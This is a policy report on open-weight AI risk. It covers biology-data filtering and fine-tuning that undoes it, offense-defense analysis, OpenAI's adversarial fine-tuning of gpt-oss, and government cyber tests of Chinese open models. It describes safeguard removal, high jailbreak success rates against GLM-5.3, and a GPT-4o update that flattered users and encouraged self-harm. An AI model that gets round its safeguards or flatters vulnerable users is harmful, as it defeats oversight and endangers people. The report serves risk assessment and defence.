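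In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. After they fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise variants of SARS-CoV-2 that escape immunity, although that virus was not in the fine-tuning data. It scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

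*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reported a cleaner experiment. It compared protein models of five sizes, trained with and without viral proteins, to measure the effect of excluding them. The exclusion worked better in larger models. Unfiltered models became better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that gain for other proteins but only 36% for viral ones.

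The average loss came mostly from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The exclusion made almost no difference to predictions about mutations in the family that includes flu, so a developer who filters out viruses cannot assume the model is equally weak on all of them.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with the size of the model, but was only about $80 for the largest. Someone would still need the right data and some skill in machine learning. The tests measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, which is a long way from making a working virus. Even so, an $80 cost would not stop anyone who had everything else needed for an attack.

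These results support controlling data, because filtering protects a published model only while the missing data are hard to get. Several people worked on both the experiments and the proposal for data levels, so their agreement is unsurprising. But the results also show the proposal's main weakness. Researchers have put viral sequences in public databases for decades, and copies exist all over the world, so a rule for new data cannot make those sequences hard to get.

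Controls can still slow the growth of functional data, since collecting it takes skilled laboratory work. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access, but she objected to posting such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

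*Science* published a shorter version of the proposal in February 2026. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who admired the proposal asked how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine designers were using the early findings. Much of that work would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

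Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and WHO did not call it a pandemic until March. An expert panel would have had to meet and decide while the most useful experiments were under way.

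Registration alone need not cause much delay. Nextstrain was publishing phylogenetic trees from GISAID's sequences by 19 January 2020, so BDL-1 controls might have added a delay of only hours or days. Requiring approval for each use is a greater worry because existing committees take so long. One remedy would be to keep data about any newly discovered human disease open unless the panel decides to restrict them.

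Opening the data in an emergency creates a lasting risk, because nobody can recall them once the outbreak is over. The exemption would also apply most often to viruses that have just been shown to spread among people. Measurements of how SARS-CoV-2 mutations affect immunity are already public and will remain so, whatever rules governments adopt for the next virus.

Scientists also have career reasons to resist controlled access. The same academic, who sits on promotion committees, explains in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities took years to start rewarding people for open software and data. Most committees would give little credit for a model or dataset released only to approved users, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to run the service. Funders could change this by covering the costs and counting such releases as publications. Until they do, a laboratory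 that volunteers for controlled access will bear most of the burden for other people's benefit.

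## When openness helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers and defenders can both read published information, so whether publication makes people safer depends on which side can do more with it, and how soon. Publishing a software flaw usually leads to a patch, but publishing the genome of a deadly virus may not speed up a vaccine.

### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions for several months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students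 at Brown University built and published their own version to show that criminals could easily do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned that computer security has unusually good defences, so the field's practices may not suit AI. Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it some other way. Publication therefore helps moderately capable attackers most, because a government laboratory might make the discovery on its own and a beginner can't follow the paper. Releasing code or a finished tool also helps less skilled attackers, which fits Litvak's finding that attackers rarely adopted hacking tools that took real understanding to use.

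Publication helps defenders, like attackers, only if it tells them something they would not have worked out themselves. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether publication gets more people working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but some fixes are much harder to spread. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

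Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits people's habits rather than their computers. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and a program that detects fakes might have to listen to everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases. That still seems right for voice cloning. But AI models have since become very good at finding software flaws. For that use, the comparison between AI and computer security works better than it did in 2020, because defenders can run the same models and patch the flaws they find.

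### A simple test

Suppose attackers exploit a weakness a times a day until a fix is in place after T days. They carry out a × T attacks in total. If publication changes the rate to a' and the time to T', the total becomes a' × T'. Harm therefore falls only if

a'/a < T/T'

Publication helps defenders more than attackers only if it shortens the wait for a fix by a larger factor than it increases attacks. The numbers in this table are invented.

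| | Software flaw | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day | Rise from 1 to 3 | Rise from 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Days until a fix | Fall from 100 to 20 | Fall from 1,000 to 800 |
| a'/a | 3 | 3 |
| T/T' | 5 | 1.25 |
| Expected attacks in total | Fall from 100 to 60 | Rise from 1 to 2.4 |

Attacks triple in both cases, but harm falls only for the software flaw. Harm from the pathogen would stay level if the vaccine were ready in about 333 days instead of 800.

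The hardest number to estimate is *a*, the rate of attacks without publication, because it includes attacks by people who would have found the weakness later on their own. If no attacker would find it without publication, *a* is zero and no fix can come fast enough to justify publication on security grounds. The Californian scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin sequence faced a situation close to this. If most attackers already know about the weakness, publication hardly raises the rate and is worthwhile even if it speeds up the fix only a little.

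Measurements of past attacks don't settle whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Bilge and Dumitraş found a rise in attacks after disclosure that was far larger than any possible gain in patching speed. But the rise is measured against the period before disclosure, and it should be compared with what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret for longer, when more attackers might have found them.

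AI can speed up both attackers and defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue that grows as new ones appear and shrinks as defenders deal with them. When AI made both sides four times as fast, the typical length of the queue did not change. When only attackers had AI, the queue became much longer. These results are calculated rather than observed, but they support looking at the ratio of attackers' speed to defenders' speed instead of at attackers' speed alone.

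### What the test leaves out

The test treats all attacks as equally bad. An attack with an engineered virus could kill millions of people, so a rise from 1 expected attack to 2.4 would matter far more than a fall from 100 break-ins to 60. Publication can also make each attack more damaging. If it doubled the damage per attack in the software example, it would increase harm by a factor of 6 and reduce it by a factor of only 5, so publication would no longer be worthwhile.

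Some attackers need to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt to enter a hospital's network independently has a 5% chance of working. If publication prevents 40 of 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99.4% to 95.4%.

Attacks rarely come at a steady rate, either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that active attackers attract others, so their number can keep growing while a flaw stays open. Fixing the flaw quickly then prevents more harm than the simple test suggests, because the later days would have had the most attacks.

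T also includes the time it takes to find the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That patching rate is far higher than the repair rate of about 4% in Anthropic's ledger of real flaws, but patches in the contest didn't have to wait for overworked maintainers.

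In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended in the same contests. When defenders had to keep services available, the difference between their success rate and the attackers' was not statistically significant. People often argue that attackers have a built-in advantage because they can easily retry a failed attack, while defenders must cover every weakness and keep their systems running. The result is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, that attackers must always win, but it doesn't show that the sides are equal. The test may have missed a real difference, and the contests did not reproduce the months that a hospital may take to install a patch.

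### Who gets the tools first

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access to AI models favours defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into any organisation they choose. This is plausible for the best attackers, but moderately capable ones could gain a great deal. Defenders' greater numbers also help only if they use the models, and Saxe accepts that the outcome depends on who adopts them and how fast.

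Restrictions on AI models can slow defenders down. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the 2026 break-in, they first tried closed commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and finished in hours what would usually take days. An AI company could also solve this problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted version of its model, but the investigators would need access before an attack begins.

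Defenders also benefit if they get a capability first. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier. Defenders with access to those closed models had that time to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable model and run it unmonitored.

This makes it hard to learn from what has happened since the release of GLM-5.3. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if anyone could have downloaded it. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws that people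 called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

The absence of a disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions. But only a short time has passed, and GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos to repair software. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, defenders would not have had that head start.

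### Marginal risk

All these comparisons set a world with a publication against a world without it. The difference in risk is the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

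1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The risk from open release can differ greatly between uses of the same technology. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop takes skill, but once someone has adapted an image model to depict a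 particular person, almost anyone can use it. Many of these models run on a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Such images had also already harmed real people.

The analysis of software flaws needs to be redone. It assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and AI has since helped double the number of flaws recorded in a year. The method itself is not at fault, and people can repeat it for each new model.

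Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one had completed all six steps. They noted that the other six could still be right about the danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Even a complete assessment would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. The six steps don't include weighing the risk against the benefits of release, and they can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

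### Compared with what?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that small additions to risk can compound even if each one looks acceptable. As an illustration, if five releases each raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 28% (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). After fifteen such releases, it would more than double.

Whether anyone notices a series of small increases in risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If five successive releases each raised risk by 5%, and developers allowed increases of up to 10%, all five would pass against the post-AI baseline. Against a fixed earlier baseline, the second would fail, because two increases of 5% come to 10.25%. The paper found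 that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some form to comparing themselves with their competitors. OpenAI's framework, for instance, let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would still have to stay more protective than the rival, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

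Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge this reliably. It may not know how capable the rival's model is or what safeguards it has. A criminal might not have heard of the rival's model, might find it harder to use, or might do more damage by combining the two models. They add that no airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

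The weakness of the comparison is clearest when the total risk is very high. A critic in the LessWrong thread *marginal risk is bs* asks readers to imagine three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same work, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice about unpublished work, because otherwise each developer can use the others' expected releases as an excuse for its own. It is less convincing for models that people can already download, because withholding a similar model won't make those unavailable.

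Developers therefore need two baselines: a current one to judge whether withholding a particular model would prevent much harm, and a fixed one to measure how far the total risk has risen. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Under the framework, developers should compare each release with existing tools and closed models, and periodically review whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold. The periodic review is a sensible addition, but one developer's review cannot cap the total risk, because all the other developers contribute to it too.

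### Who should have to prove what

Few complete assessments exist, so the outcome often depends on who has to supply the evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and require evidence from those who want restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should instead open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. An article in Tech Policy Press would require every developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level, whether or not it releases the weights, and points out that closed models have caused some of the most disturbing recent incidents.

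The burden of proof should depend on how easily people can correct a mistake. For software flaws that defenders can patch quickly, those who want secrecy should have to justify it, because secrecy also delays the patch. For knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen, the publisher should have to justify releasing it beforehand, because a fix may take years and nobody can withdraw what is already public. An open-weight model that is good at both biology and hacking has to meet the stricter standard, because its developer cannot release one ability without the other unless it permanently removes the dangerous one.

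Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so the stricter standard must be one that developers can meet. Completing the six steps and publishing the results would be a reasonable minimum. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did part of this for its open-weight models, comparing their dangerous abilities with those of open and closed models already available. A small laboratory could not afford such a study for every release. Tse and colleagues would ask for only a simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier, which is fair as long as someone keeps checking where the frontier is.

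## What changes when an AI model's weights are published

A company that hosts its own AI model can correct a mistake for as long as people use the model, but it gives up most of that power if it publishes the weights, whatever the terms of its licence.

### Control by control

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can log requests and look for suspicious patterns | Only the user sees the requests |
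| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | The developer can supply filters, but users can switch them off |
| Refusals learned in training | Users can sometimes get around them | Users can also remove them from their copy |
| Account bans | The company can exclude a user | There is no account to close |
| Updates | Every user gets a correction at once | Each user decides whether to install it |
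| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates the last two rows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. People were later downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and a corrected version would have reached only the users who chose to install it.

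Controls on hosted models also fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. With a hosted model, though, the company can notice the attack and respond. Bengio and colleagues add that open models can make closed ones less safe, because attackers can search an open model for weaknesses in private and then try them on similar closed models.

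A model can easily lose its tendency to refuse because that tendency is separate from its knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for policymakers, explains that refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but does not remove that knowledge from the weights.

### What still limits users

A published model still refuses some requests when used unmodified. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to disable its safeguards. But skill matters less than it used to, because other people have already made and shared thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled.

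Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. Hosting companies can log requests and ban customers, much as OpenAI can. This protects the public from careless misusers, but a careful one will choose a lax host or run the model themselves.

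Running the largest models without a host requires a server with many specialised chips, which costs far more than most individuals can spend. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates Amazon Ergo the best American open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes of memory, roughly 34 times what a top gaming graphics card holds. But anyone with a credit card can rent a suitable server by the hour, so the cost hinders students and hobbyists more than organised criminals. Smaller models, such as gpt-oss-20b, run on a good laptop.

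### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers who published weights mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are limited evidence of a model's risk when users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

The imagined attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Stating this clearly was good practice, because tests are hard to interpret or compare when developers leave the attacker's skills, money and time vague, as Zhang (2026) writes that they often do in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

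The researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no requests and was still about as capable in general. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and laboratory protocols with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking contests. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

OpenAI compared the versions of gpt-oss that had been given extra training with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 after the extra training, it was probably below High too. The researchers also tested three leading open models in biology, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. If these already did about as well as gpt-oss, publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

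| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Never better |
| Open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at written answers about biological threats, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | No measured comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

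The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. gpt-oss mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and practice on hacking puzzles did little to fix these general weaknesses. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live system they would attract attention.

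OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers thought it might add slightly to the biological capability that was already freely available, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The study has several limits and acknowledges most of them. The training dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Better tools might have improved the model's performance. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack, and some results were too noisy to distinguish two models with confidence. The researchers also did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably understated what an attacker could already do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't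 undermine the decision to publish.

A more basic problem is that a model can fail a test because nobody has found the right way to use it. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even so, the study was far more informative than a count of refusals would have been. It also warned that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases, which is roughly what happened in cybersecurity.

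### What later tests found

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, part of NIST, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their main test measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The test used 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 was still the best open model on the test at the time, and its safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

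Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI. The comparison also matters less than it seems, because users who could modify the model could have removed even strong safeguards. But it does show that an attacker needed little skill to get past the safeguards GLM-5.3 had.

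In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. This was a demonstration, and no one was attacked. But it suggests that the usual delay between fixing a flaw and distributing the update has become dangerous, even for a project with professional security staff.

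By December an open model had caught up with one of Anthropic's restricted closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes attacks on three simulated company networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, the results show only that the two are roughly equal. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

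Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. Two newer closed models from OpenAI had just broken into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Closed models therefore remain ahead. But only 16 months earlier, OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss had failed on simulated networks that were mostly easy. The networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, OpenAI's reassuring findings on hacking clearly no longer apply to the best open models.

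### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index. In *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open technology, estimated the delay from the length of the tasks models can complete.

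| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
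| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The delay changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap has widened every day since because no better open model has appeared. The delay in general ability shows no obvious trend over a longer period. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. AISI found that the delay in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and has stayed roughly the same since.

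These figures are measured from the public release of the closed models, and companies often have better models that they have not released. Test scores can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are in practice. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite its good scores, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the same programming tasks as paid models.

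### What a few months buy

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But Anthropic's ledger shows a low repair rate, so many of these flaws were probably still unfixed when GLM-5.3 was released.

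A few months is enough time to repair a browser but very little time to change a hospital's equipment or a country's rules. The American policy on screening synthetic DNA, for instance, takes full effect about eleven months after the White House announced it. If testers found that a closed model could help novices make a pathogen, an open model might well be able to do the same before similar rules took effect.

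The delay also gives governments a chance to see how people misuse a closed model while its owner can still monitor them and intervene. This is most useful if the owner reports the misuse it finds and open developers consider those reports before they publish weights.

### Safeguards that might survive release

A developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *The Open-Weight Problem* summarises an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed texts on biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did little better than guessing on questions about such threats, but kept their general abilities. They still scored well below an unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens of text on these threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training,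 though it also removed many harmless documents.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in documents supplied by a user or a search tool, and no defence in the experiment withstood such documents combined with further training. The models were also tiny by current standards, with less than a hundredth of Amazon Ergo's parameters.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several general biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on the full datasets. Perhaps half the material on a subject is enough for a model to learn it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that the results depend on how the data is filtered, and that removing an entire scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow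 topic. The protein models that regained their missing abilities for about $80 are another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

It would also be hard to filter out hacking, because a model with no understanding of software flaws would be a poor programmer.

Modular training is meant to make use of the data that filtering would discard. The developer trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in one part of it, then deletes that part before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the complete model on its own computers for vetted scientists. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested one version of this method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring it took seven times as much further training as it did after an older method of removing knowledge. This is promising, but seven times as much may still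 be a small amount of training, and the result may not hold for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is trained on far more than Wikipedia.

Other researchers have tried to make finished models resist tampering. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the test could make such protection look much weaker. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase how much training that takes. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful data before training can work ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards.

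No one has yet shown that any of these methods can protect a published model as capable as the best current ones. The evidence is strongest for filtering, and a developer worried about biological misuse has little reason not to try it.

### Harm that has already happened

The clearest harm comes from image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, found that users of one dark web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It judged almost 3,000 of them illegal under British law. Some such images depict real children, including past victims of abuse.

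Hosted models can cause this harm too. In January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. xAI restricted the feature after public anger and pressure from regulators, but nobody can restrict the image models that offenders have already downloaded.

There is less documented misuse of open language models. Criminals have sold chatbots for writing scam emails and malware since at least 2023, and the seller of an early one, WormGPT, said it used an open model. Researchers at a Chinese military academy adapted Llama for intelligence work. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to write commands for infected computers to run, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. However, the malware accessed Qwen through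 a hosting service, so the attackers did not need to download the weights.

Some reports of misuse have been false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, but the program was a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

Most of the detailed reports of misuse concern closed models, but this does not show that criminals prefer them, because AI companies write many of those reports from their own logs. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, and the victims might never have learned that AI was involved.

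### Harm that people fear

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on an open-weight model, or traced a cyberattack with nationwide effects to one. The lack of a traced cyberattack is weak reassurance, because models with the necessary skill have been available for only a few months and attackers' tools are hard to identify afterwards.

The worry about biology rests on how models perform in tests. In its review of AI trends, AISI found that the best models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An open model that reaches the same level some months later has no such safeguards, or only ones that users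 can remove. Its advice could remove one obstacle to making a weapon, though an attacker would still need materials, practical skill and a way around DNA screening.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a small biological attack aided by AI would frighten governments into banning open weights before a large one could happen. Its reasoning is that most biological attacks by individuals and small groups have killed nobody, and that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. The essay admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small attack might never come.

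A more serious objection to waiting for an attack before banning open releases is that the ban would stop only new releases. The model that helped the attacker would already be on thousands of computers. The case for waiting is stronger for hacking, because defenders can patch the targeted software after an attack.

### What users gain

Independent researchers can examine an open model in ways that a closed model's owner rarely allows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best. The experiments on filtering and tampering also depend on access to weights. However, researchers studying how models work can often use a less capable model, and developers can give trusted researchers access without publishing the weights.

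Privacy is a more direct benefit. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. Hugging Face had this advantage when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the 2026 break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are reasonable, since an open model helped a technology company with skilled staff but would help a small hospital much less.

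Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. AISI found in its tests that open models were much cheaper to run for hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Low prices make it easier for a small business to check its own software and for an attacker to try the same thing on a thousand targets.

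Some of the most persuasive examples in favour of open models involve modest ones. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Neither needs a model that can break into a company network. These examples are a good reason not to restrict open models in general, but they don't justify publishing the most capable ones.

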